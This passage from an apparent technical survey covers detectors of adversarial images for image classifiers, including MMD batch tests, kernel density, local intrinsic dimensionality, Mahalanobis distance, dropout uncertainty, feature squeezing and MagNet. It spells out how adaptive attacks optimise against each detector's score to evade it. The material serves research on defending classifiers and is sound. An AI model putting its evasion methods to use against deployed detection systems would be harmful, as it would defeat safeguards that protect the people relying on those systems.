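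The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between the two sets. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two images. The Gaussian kernel, which Grosse and colleagues used, equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the L2 distance between them grows. With x and x′ standing for different images from the first set, and y and y′ for different images from the second, the squared MMD is

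$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\, k(x, x') + \text{avg}\, k(y, y') - 2\,\text{avg}\, k(x, y)$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Chance alone still produces some discrepancy, so the defender uses a permutation test to judge whether the value is unusually large:

1. Compute the MMD between the clean set and the suspect set, and call it a.
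2. Mix all the images together, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the MMD between these, called b.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Take the share of shuffles in which b is at least as large as a. This is the p-value, and if it is below 0.05, conclude that the two sets come from different distributions.

For example, if b is at least as large as a in 100 of 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01 and the defender concludes that the suspect set is adversarial.

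Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, because the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. With enough images, the test should detect any such difference. However, their argument doesn't limit how many images the test needs, and in their MNIST experiments that number depended on the attack.

| Images | Typical change | MMD from training images | Batch size for reliable detection |
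|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | None | 0.105 | – |
| Attack on a decision tree | 1 pixel | 0.100 | Not detected with 500 |
| JSMA | About 20 pixels | 0.140 | 100 |
| Fast gradient sign | Up to 0.275 per pixel | 0.603 | 50 |

The attack on a decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no rules) produced images that the tree misclassified, but they were no further from the training set than clean images were. The fast gradient sign method was easy to detect because it takes a single step, which changes nearly every pixel by a large amount. A statistical difference found under one attack may therefore be specific to that attack.

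The Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes. When Carlini and Wagner ran the test on images made with their attack, they found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They had not adapted the attack to evade the test. They concluded that statistical tests would need substantial changes to detect adversarial images.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, first confirmed that the original test failed on CIFAR-10, using six attacks. They blamed the test's Gaussian kernel, which compares images pixel by pixel, and the earlier researchers' failure to tune how quickly its similarity falls with distance. Two photographs of cats can differ at almost every pixel, so pixel distance is a poor guide to whether images are alike. When they used a tuned kernel that compared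 the features a classifier extracts from each image, the test did find a difference between clean and adversarial images. The original failure therefore reflects a weak test and doesn't show that the two distributions are the same.

Gao and colleagues also found a problem with the permutation procedure, which assumes that the images are independent. An attacker who makes several adversarial images from one photograph breaks this assumption, and the test may then report differences more often than its 5% threshold allows. They replaced permutation with a resampling method that accounts for this dependence. Research on batch detection continues, and *USAD* (2026) uses their test as a baseline.

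## Density and distance tests in the network's feature space

Gao and colleagues made the batch test work by comparing features instead of pixels. Earlier detectors for single images also used features. They record the values an image produces inside the classifier and flag the image if these are unlike the values from training images.

### Why features looked like a better place to search

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called its features. The final step computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features, so the earlier layers must already have moved images of the same class together and different classes apart, since images are not grouped this way in pixel space.

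In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues assumed that natural images of a class lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image off it. They expected the network's deeper layers to flatten these surfaces, which would make it easier to measure an image's distance from them.

Feinman and colleagues distinguished three places where an adversarial image might lie: far from the surface of the class that the classifier wrongly chose, close to that surface but far from the boundary between the two classes, or close to both. A distance test works well only in the first case, so they combined theirs with a measure of how much the classifier's predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off.

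### Kernel density

Their distance test estimates how densely training images surround the new image in feature space. Let t be the label that the classifier gave to image x, X_t the training images of that class, and φ(x) the features of x. The density estimate is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each term is the Gaussian kernel from the batch test, now applied to features, and the detector flags x if the average falls below a threshold. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the estimate barely changes from place to place. (Carlini and Wagner printed the formula without its minus sign, which would give the most distant images the highest scores.)

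Suppose σ is 1, the class has three training images, and their features lie at distances 1, 1 and 2 from those of the new image. The density is (0.368 + 0.368 + 0.018) / 3 = 0.25, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 flags the image. If the attacker then alters the image so that the distances become 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the density rises to (0.779 + 0.779 + 0.105) / 3 = 0.55 and the image passes.

Feinman and colleagues tested a detector that combined density and prediction variance against five attacks. Counting both clean and randomly altered images as harmless, its overall AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. They also tracked the density of several MNIST images during an iterative attack. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, usually crossing near the step at which the label changed. Although the attack targeted only the classifier,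 it also moved the features in the direction that makes detection less likely.

### The re-test of kernel density

Carlini and Wagner found that density alone detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the photographs they came from, so a detector that flags low-density images would not work at any threshold.

Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner images had a lower density than the originals. They had used a version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and their images lay at an average L2 distance of 2.70 from the originals, about 16 times the 0.169 that the L2 version needed in the re-test. Their classifier was also different, a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet, a deeper network whose layers add corrections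 to their input, with 91.5% accuracy.

Later measurements suggest that how well density detects attacks depends on the classifier. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) also used a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, and density had an AUC of 0.91 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a ResNet, and density combined with the classifier's confidence had an AUC of only 0.56. The comparison is rough because the detectors and attack settings were not identical.

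On MNIST, where density did detect the ordinary attack, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the objective:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \big(\ell(x') + d(x')\big)$$

$$d(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for not reaching the target class, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The new penalty is zero once the image's density is at least that of half the training images. In the earlier example, if the median density were 0.3, the penalty would start at 1.39 − 1.20 = 0.19 and reach zero at a density of 0.3, well before 0.55. The logarithm also gives the search a usable slope. An image at distance 4 from every training image has a density of about one ten-millionth. A small step hardly changes this density, but its logarithm changes steadily.

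They ran the attack in two stages. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack first produced an image that fooled the classifier, and gradient descent on the full objective then altered that image until the detector accepted it. The split let them use one value of c for reaching the wrong class and another for evading the detector. To save time, they computed the density from 100 randomly chosen training images, less than 5% of the total.

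The attack succeeded at an average distance of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. This 86% increase is much larger than the 10% to 13% increase from second networks on MNIST, and people begin to notice the changes at this distance. Hiding the training data did not increase the distance further when the defender used 95% of the data and the attacker built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5%.

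### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argued that density does not capture how an image's neighbours are spread out around it. They drew an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point differed in this spread but had the same density, the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, and the same average distance to them.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples it, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2^m. Natural images should lie near a surface with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it should push the image off that surface into a region where neighbours spread in many more directions.

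The detector estimates the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k to the image's k nearest neighbours, where r_k is the largest:

$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \cdots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is 10.5, because most neighbours lie near the outer edge in a high-dimensional space.

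Ma and colleagues computed this value at every layer of the classifier, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images. A logistic regression then converted a weighted sum of the values into a probability that the image was adversarial. Its AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN, but only 0.82 against the one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10. When trained only on images from the one-step attack, it still reached 0.93 on Carlini-Wagner images.

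They also tried to evade the detector by adding the LID score to the attack's objective. When the detector used only the layer before the softmax, the attack failed on all 1,000 MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. When the detector used every layer, the attack always failed. They concluded that including LID in the objective does not make detection harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, evaded the LID detector without targeting it. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make high-confidence adversarial images against the unprotected classifier, and LID failed to detect them. An attacker who knows the detector can make the same images, so the earlier adaptive attack failed almost completely because its search was poor. The search may have been poor because the gradient of the LID score changes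 abruptly whenever a different training image becomes one of the nearest neighbours.

Ma and colleagues had tested only low-confidence images from the Carlini-Wagner attack and left other confidence levels for future work. They also told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend the classifier as a defence. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, confirmed that the classifier's performance depends on the confidence level, and found it ineffective against images made on a different network. *ML-LOO* (2019) mixed Carlini-Wagner images of different confidence levels and reported that LID, density combined with prediction variance, and the Mahalanobis detector all failed to detect them effectively.

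### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee and colleagues, summarises each class by the average of its training features and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. It scales the distance by how much the features normally vary, in the same way that whitening scales principal components. Let μ_c be the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score is

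$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\varphi(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\varphi(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

A low score suggests that an image is adversarial. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 within each class. If an image lies 1 away from the nearest class average on both, the first feature is 10 standard deviations out and adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the second is half a standard deviation out and adds 0.25. Euclidean distance would count the two features equally.

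The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues pointed out that if this is true, the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier, so features trained for a softmax might be roughly Gaussian. As a check, they assigned each image to the class whose average features were nearest. On CIFAR-10 this gave 94.1% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the ResNet's own output.

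The detector also shifts an image's pixels slightly before scoring it, in the direction that raises the score. This tends to raise the scores of normal images more than those of abnormal ones. The detector then computes a score at each of several layers and combines the scores with logistic regression.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the full detector had an AUC of 0.958 against Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 0.822 for LID. Training the regression only on one-step images lowered the detector's AUC to 0.939. The paper's introduction gives almost the same pair of numbers as the share of adversarial images caught at a 5% false positive rate, a stronger claim than the results table supports. The attacks also used large perturbations. Their average L-infinity distance was 0.25 for the one-step images, about eight times the standard budget of 8/255, and 0.08 for the Carlini-Wagner images.

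*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) casts doubt on the class-based explanation of why the detector works. It replaces the class averages with a single average for all training images, and the detector works almost as well. Against Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, with a DenseNet, the AUC fell only from 0.849 to 0.823. Leaving out the nine highest-variance principal components of the features gave 0.839. Much of the signal therefore comes from directions in which normal features hardly vary. Li and Li had refused to rely on this kind of signal because an attacker could remove it.

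### Attacks on the Mahalanobis detector

To simulate an attacker who knows the detector, Lee and colleagues searched for images that minimise the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. These images looked like random noise. The classifier gave them the chosen label, but the detector could still tell them from CIFAR-10 images, and they concluded that the detector was robust. The test did not address the usual threat, in which the attacker starts from a photograph and needs to change it only slightly.

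*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports that adaptive attacks with full knowledge had already broken the detector. It attributes this to overlap between the features of adversarial and natural images, which no distance threshold can separate. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline on medical scans and describes it as good against typical attacks but vulnerable to adaptive ones.

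*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives figures for a direct attack, although on an unusual problem. Its attacker changes a CIFAR-10 image heavily, by an L2 distance of about 12, while making the classifier keep the original label. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it. The attacker then minimised

$$\text{CE}(x', y) + \lambda \, d_{\text{Maha}}(x')$$

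where the first term is the classifier's loss for the original label y and the second is the Mahalanobis distance. Detection fell to 0% over a wide range of values for the weight λ, with no loss of success and no change in the size of the alteration. A second detector, fitted to separate data that the attacker never saw, also caught none of the images. A version of the attack aimed at two layers evaded detectors with shared and with separate covariance matrices.

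These attackers could change the image far more than an ordinary perturbation budget allows, so the 0% figure does not apply to small changes. It does show that the distance is smooth enough for gradient descent to optimize, and that knowing the type of detector was enough to bypass it.

### Generative classifiers

The Mahalanobis method is a simple generative classifier when it assigns an image to the class with the nearest average. A generative classifier models what the images or features of each class look like and picks the class under which the new image is most likely, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. The same model can be used to detect adversarial images, because an image that is unlikely under every class is suspicious.

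Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the Gaussian distributions with deep generative networks and rejected images with a low likelihood. They reported that this defence worked against many recent attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented it and twelve other published defences, designing an attack for each.

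### Sixteen out-of-distribution detectors

Lee and colleagues also designed their score to find out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike anything in the training data, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Many detectors now do this, and a user might expect them to flag adversarial images too. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested sixteen that work with an already trained classifier. Their attacks targeted only the classifier, as a zero-knowledge attacker's would.

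None of the sixteen performed adequately. The table gives the AUC of five of them for a ResNet on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD and the fast gradient sign method.

| Detector | PGD | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
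| Highest class probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Rescaled features (SCALE) | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only the two Mahalanobis methods partly succeeded. The original one separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool, which stops soon after the label changes. On CIFAR-10, however, its AUC against PGD was 0.84, and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images missed 48% of the PGD images.

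An AUC near zero, which is worse than chance, means the detector almost always scored PGD images as more normal than clean photographs. PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss after the label has changed, so it tends to produce images that the classifier labels wrongly with great confidence. Detectors that treat confidence as a sign of normality score these images as exceptionally normal. The Mahalanobis distance probably caught them because it penalises features that overshoot the class average in any direction. A defender could instead flag images that look too normal, but an attacker could then stop earlier, as DeepFool does.

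### Moving features to the wrong class

All these detectors judge an image by features that the attacker can change. To fool the classifier, the attacker must move the features across a boundary into the wrong class. Moving them further, to where training images of that class lie, raises the density and lowers the Mahalanobis distance. If the features of an altered cat photograph matched those of a real truck photograph, a detector that uses only those features would give both images the same result.

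This does not guarantee that a small enough change to the cat exists. The MNIST attack on kernel density needed almost twice the usual distance, and an attack on a detector that also examines early layers, which stay closer to the pixels, could need even more. How much more depends on how far a small change in the pixels can move the features, which is a long way in classifiers that are easy to fool.

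## Checking whether a prediction survives dropout, blurring and filtering

Density and distance tests judge an image by where its features lie. Another group of detectors judges it by how stable its label is. A clear photograph of a cat should keep the label "cat" if the classifier or the image changes slightly. An adversarial image often lies just past the boundary of the wrong class, so its label may depend on details that a slight change would destroy. One detector changes the classifier at random, and others blur, round or rebuild the image. (Later detectors add random noise to the image, or compare two networks that differ in sensitivity.)

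### Random changes to the network

Dropout is a training method that switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability, often one half, at every training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on, so each pass through the network gave a slightly different prediction for the same image. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible networks. The spread of the predictions therefore estimates how uncertain the model is. An attacker can easily raise the probability that a single network gives to the wrong class, but must do more to make many altered versions of it agree.

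Let F_r(x) be the list of class probabilities on pass r, and L the number of passes. The uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The detector sums the variances of the class probabilities across repeated passes with dropout, and flags the image if the sum exceeds a threshold τ. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes. In their re-test, Carlini and Wagner set τ to 0.02 and used 30 passes, because the result hardly changed above 20.

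If all 30 passes give identical probabilities, U is zero. If 29 passes give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is (29/30)² + (1/30)² = 0.936. U is then 0.064, so one complete reversal is enough to flag the image.

On MNIST, this detector detected 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images with a false positive rate below 1%. It detected 75% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Most of the other detectors in the re-test did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

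However, the original measurements already showed a weakness in the uncertainty test. Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative gradient attack on CIFAR-10. Uncertainty rose above that of the original photograph for 83.4% of the images when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when it continued well past that point. The longer attack moved images so far into the wrong class that dropout rarely changed their label. Nearly all of these images had a lower feature density than the originals, so the density test could still catch them.

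### Two attempts to defeat dropout

Carlini and Wagner first reused the merged function G from their attack on second networks, replacing the detector's score with U(x) − τ. The detector still caught 60% of the images.

Gradient descent stalls because the formula for U uses probabilities, not logits. Suppose half the passes give the target class a probability of 99.99% and the other half give it 0.01%. U is then about 0.5, far above the threshold, but a small change to the image hardly changes any of these probabilities. Other objectives built on probabilities have the same problem.

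The second attack left U out of the objective. U is low whenever all the passes agree, so it is enough to make them all choose the target class t. Carlini and Wagner drew K random dropout patterns and held each one fixed, which gave them K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K. They then computed the usual penalty ℓ on each network's logits and added up the results:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

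If K is large enough, an image that fools all K networks will very probably fool the next random one too. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Averaging an attack over a defence's random choices is a general method, now usually called expectation over transformation.

The attack had to change the images much more than usual. On MNIST, the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to the point where people notice the change. Carlini and Wagner called this the largest distortion needed to bypass any of the ten detectors, although they gave 3.81 for kernel density. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose to 1.1, which they described as a fivefold increase, but it is more than six times the 0.169 they reported for an undefended classifier. They still found the CIFAR-10 changes imperceptible. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 1.1 changes each value by about 5 on the 0-to-255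 scale.

Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. An attacker who knows every parameter still cannot predict which units the detector will switch off, so the attacker has to make an image that works on unseen networks, which is almost the same task as attacking without knowing the parameters. When Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different data and attacked one of them, 90% of the resulting MNIST images also fooled the other. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer between networks need about four times the distortion of images that do not, which explains most of the increase in distortion there.

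Perfect knowledge therefore gave an attacker little advantage over limited knowledge, and Carlini and Wagner counted this as a success for the defence. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work, because it might detect adversarial images if someone could stop them from transferring. But the detector had only forced attackers to make larger changes to each image, and on CIFAR-10 the extra change was invisible.

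### Blurring the image

Li and Li tried a simpler change, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it to recover the correct labels of adversarial images that their cascade had already identified. On ImageNet, this blur raised the share of adversarial images with the correct label among the classifier's top five predictions from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered originals. They called the experiment "overly simplistic" and wanted mainly to show how easily some perturbations cancel out.

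Blurring can nearly cancel an attack that changes pixels in a checkerboard pattern. If the attack alternately adds and subtracts 0.09, each 3 by 3 block contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so averaging the block leaves a change of only 0.01. But if the attack adds 0.09 to every pixel in a broad patch, most of the patch still has the full change after blurring.

When Carlini and Wagner blurred low-confidence images from their own attack, the classifier labelled 80% of them correctly. An attacker unaware of the blur could still succeed with high-confidence images, but these needed three times the distortion. Averaging a 3×3 block of pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights of one ninth, so a classifier that blurs its input is a classifier with one more layer. An attacker who knows about the blur can attack this longer network directly. When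 Carlini and Wagner did so, the average distortion needed did not increase.

This attack only had to fool the classifier on the blurred image. A detector that compares the predictions before and after blurring is harder to fool, because one image must produce the same wrong label both times.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector that makes this comparison. They argued that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers unnecessary freedom, so they removed detail in two ways. Reducing the colour depth to b bits rounds every pixel value to one of 2^b levels, so a 1-bit image contains only black and white. The rounding erases small changes to many pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases large changes to a few isolated pixels.

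The classifier runs on the original image, the rounded image and the smoothed image. The detector compares each pair of the resulting probability lists by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, and flags the image if the largest distance exceeds a threshold. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the original image and 0.2, 0.8 and 0 for the smoothed one, the distance is 1.4 out of a possible 2. The best threshold on MNIST was 0.3076.

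Xu and colleagues reported that the detector caught 98% of adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false positive rate of about 5%. They used eleven attacks, none of which took the detector into account. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues could not guarantee that an adaptive attack would fail, but they expected the detector to make one considerably harder, even for an attacker with full knowledge of it. They also argued that an online service could detect an attacker's unsuccessful attempts and block the account. Blocking helps only against attackers who have to query the service during their search, and an attacker with a copy of the system doesn't have to.

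Warren He and colleagues tested these expectations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rounding hinders gradient descent because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero. So they optimised the image on the network without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

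For the full detector, they optimised the image against the plain and smoothed versions together. They left the rounded version out of the gradient but included it when computing the detector's score, and on MNIST they kept only images that scored below the threshold. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, at the following average L2 distances:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
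| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter barely helped, and on MNIST a 5 by 5 filter made attacks easier, reducing the distance to 0.612. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168 on the full detector, compared with 0.225 for the original photographs, so a detector that flags high scores would be more likely to flag the photographs than the adversarial images.

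The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.945 for rounding alone is probably too high. An image that passes the full detector has similar predictions with and without rounding, so it will almost always fool the classifier with rounding alone. The closest image that defeats rounding should therefore be no further away than about 0.601, so the search must have missed closer images.

On MNIST, the detector forced the attacker to change images more. He et al. described a distance of 4.76 as very small, but it is more than three times the distance needed without the detector and exceeds the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes to a digit.

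An attacker may not need a new objective. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks bypass feature squeezing at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. High-confidence adversarial images had defeated the local intrinsic dimensionality detector in the same way.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, rebuilt the image with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Because they trained it only on clean images, it should reproduce clean images accurately and adversarial ones less well. MagNet uses the rebuilt image AE(x) in three ways:

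- **Reconstruction error.** One type of detector flags the image if the distance between x and AE(x) exceeds a threshold.
- **Change in prediction.** Another type flags it if the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x) differ too much.
- **Reforming.** If every detector accepts the image, the classifier labels a rebuilt version instead of the original.

The second type of detector measures the difference between two probability lists P and Q by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the two lists, this is

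$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two lists of probabilities is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge. Meng and Chen divide the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40 before computing the probabilities, because two very confident predictions can otherwise look identical. With two classes, for example, logits of 20 and 0 give the first class a probability of almost 100%, and so do logits of 10 and 0. At a temperature of 10, the first class's probabilities become 88% and 73%.

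Each detector's threshold was set using clean images, to limit the share it wrongly flagged. On MNIST, the limit was 0.1% for each detector. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.5% for the reconstruction error detector and 1% for each of two divergence detectors. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet flagged or correctly labelled more than 99% of the images from nine of ten attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 76.3% to 100%. The detectors caught high-confidence images, which the autoencoder reproduced badly, and reforming corrected low-confidence ones. Both worked less well at intermediate confidence levels, but their combined success rate stayed above 80%.

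Meng and Chen did not claim to stop an attacker with full knowledge. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reforming autoencoder, every resulting image fooled it. As a remedy, they trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. Images made against one autoencoder almost always worked on that one, but the classifier correctly labelled more than 90% of them when MagNet used another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 80%.

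The attacker in this test targeted only one autoencoder at a time. Meng and Chen had acknowledged that an attacker could try to fool the whole collection, but they did not test this.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran a similar attack without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and used them as both reformers R_j and detectors D_j. They then solved

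$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

The first sum is the usual penalty for missing the target class, applied to each rebuilt image. The second is zero only when every detector accepts the image. The attackers gave each requirement its own weight, c or d, and set both together by binary search. They also set their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, instead of the real detectors' 0.1%, so that images that passed the stricter test had some margin on the real one.

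The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that a defender who relies on hidden parameters should test against images made on a copy of the defence, because images made on an unprotected classifier are a much weaker test.

They also broke a similar defence, APE-GAN, which cleans each image with a generator network. Cleaning moved their adversarial images even further from the originals. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that attackers who did not know about MagNet could also bypass it if they measured their changes to the image by L1 distance.

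### Combining weak defences

Feature squeezing and MagNet both combine several weak tests, on the assumption that each will detect adversarial images the others miss. The benefit for feature squeezing was modest, as the full detector raised the distance on MNIST by 23% over rounding alone and gave no such increase on CIFAR-10.

He and colleagues also attacked a group of 21 digit classifiers designed by Abbasi and Gagné. One classifier recognises all ten digits. Each digit also has two specialists, one trained on the digits that attacks most often confuse it with and one trained on the remaining digits. Disagreement among the classifiers suggests an attack. He and colleagues summed the penalty over every classifier that could output the target digit, the method that had also defeated dropout. The vote for the wrong digit was unanimous on every image they produced. These images were an average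 distance of 2.50 from the originals, 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

The third combination that He and colleagues tested consisted of the separate network, the inner-layer network and kernel density. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the distance from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. They attributed the small gain to transfer between detectors, but transfer was uneven. More than 90% of the images made to evade either network also evaded kernel density, while only about 20% of those made to evade kernel density evaded either network. Optimising against all three detectors together therefore mattered too, because it found images that evaded them all even where transfer was poor.

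*ATHENA* (2020) argues that such combinations were too small. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Two or three transformations rarely work against every attack, but a larger and more varied set can work against more of them. An attacker who knows the set can still optimise against all the classifiers together, so a larger set helps only if fewer small changes to an image fool enough of them at once.

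## Tests of how predictions respond to random noise

Two detectors from 2019 add random noise to the image, whereas feature squeezing alters it in fixed ways. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how noise shifts the logits. Yu, Hu and colleagues, in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined a noise test with a count of how many attack steps it takes to change the image's label. Both groups ran adaptive attacks on their own detectors and reported that they still caught many of the images, but other researchers soon evaded both detectors almost completely.

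### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues started from a conjecture that common attacks find changes tailored to the exact pixel values of one image. Noise should partly undo such a change, so the logits should drift back towards the true class. There was some reason to expect this. At a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 adversarial image was only about 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. The drift was usually too small to restore the correct label, so the detector examines the logits:

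1. Run the classifier on the image x and call the predicted class p. For every other class i, compute the gap between the logits of i and p. The gap is negative, because p has the highest logit.
2. Add random noise η to the image, compute the same gaps again, and record how far each has shifted.
3. Standardise each shift, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the shifts that clean training images show for that pair of classes.
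4. Average the standardised shifts over many noise samples, and flag the image if the average for any class i reaches the threshold for that pair.

In symbols, the shift and its standardised average are

$$g_i(x,\eta) = \big(Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_p\big) - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_p\big)$$

$$\bar{g}_i(x) = \underset{\eta}{\text{avg}}\; \frac{g_i(x,\eta) - \mu_{p,i}}{\sigma_{p,i}}$$

Suppose an altered cat photograph has a logit of 8 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", so the cat logit minus the dog logit is −3. Over many noisy copies, the logits average 7 for "dog" and 6.5 for "cat", which changes the gap to −0.5, a shift of 2.5. If clean dog photographs show an average shift of 0.4 towards "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is 4.2. A detector with a threshold of 3 flags the image. The shift is standardised separately for each pair of classes because some pairs are easier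 to confuse, so a shift that is normal between dogs and cats might be suspicious between dogs and trucks.

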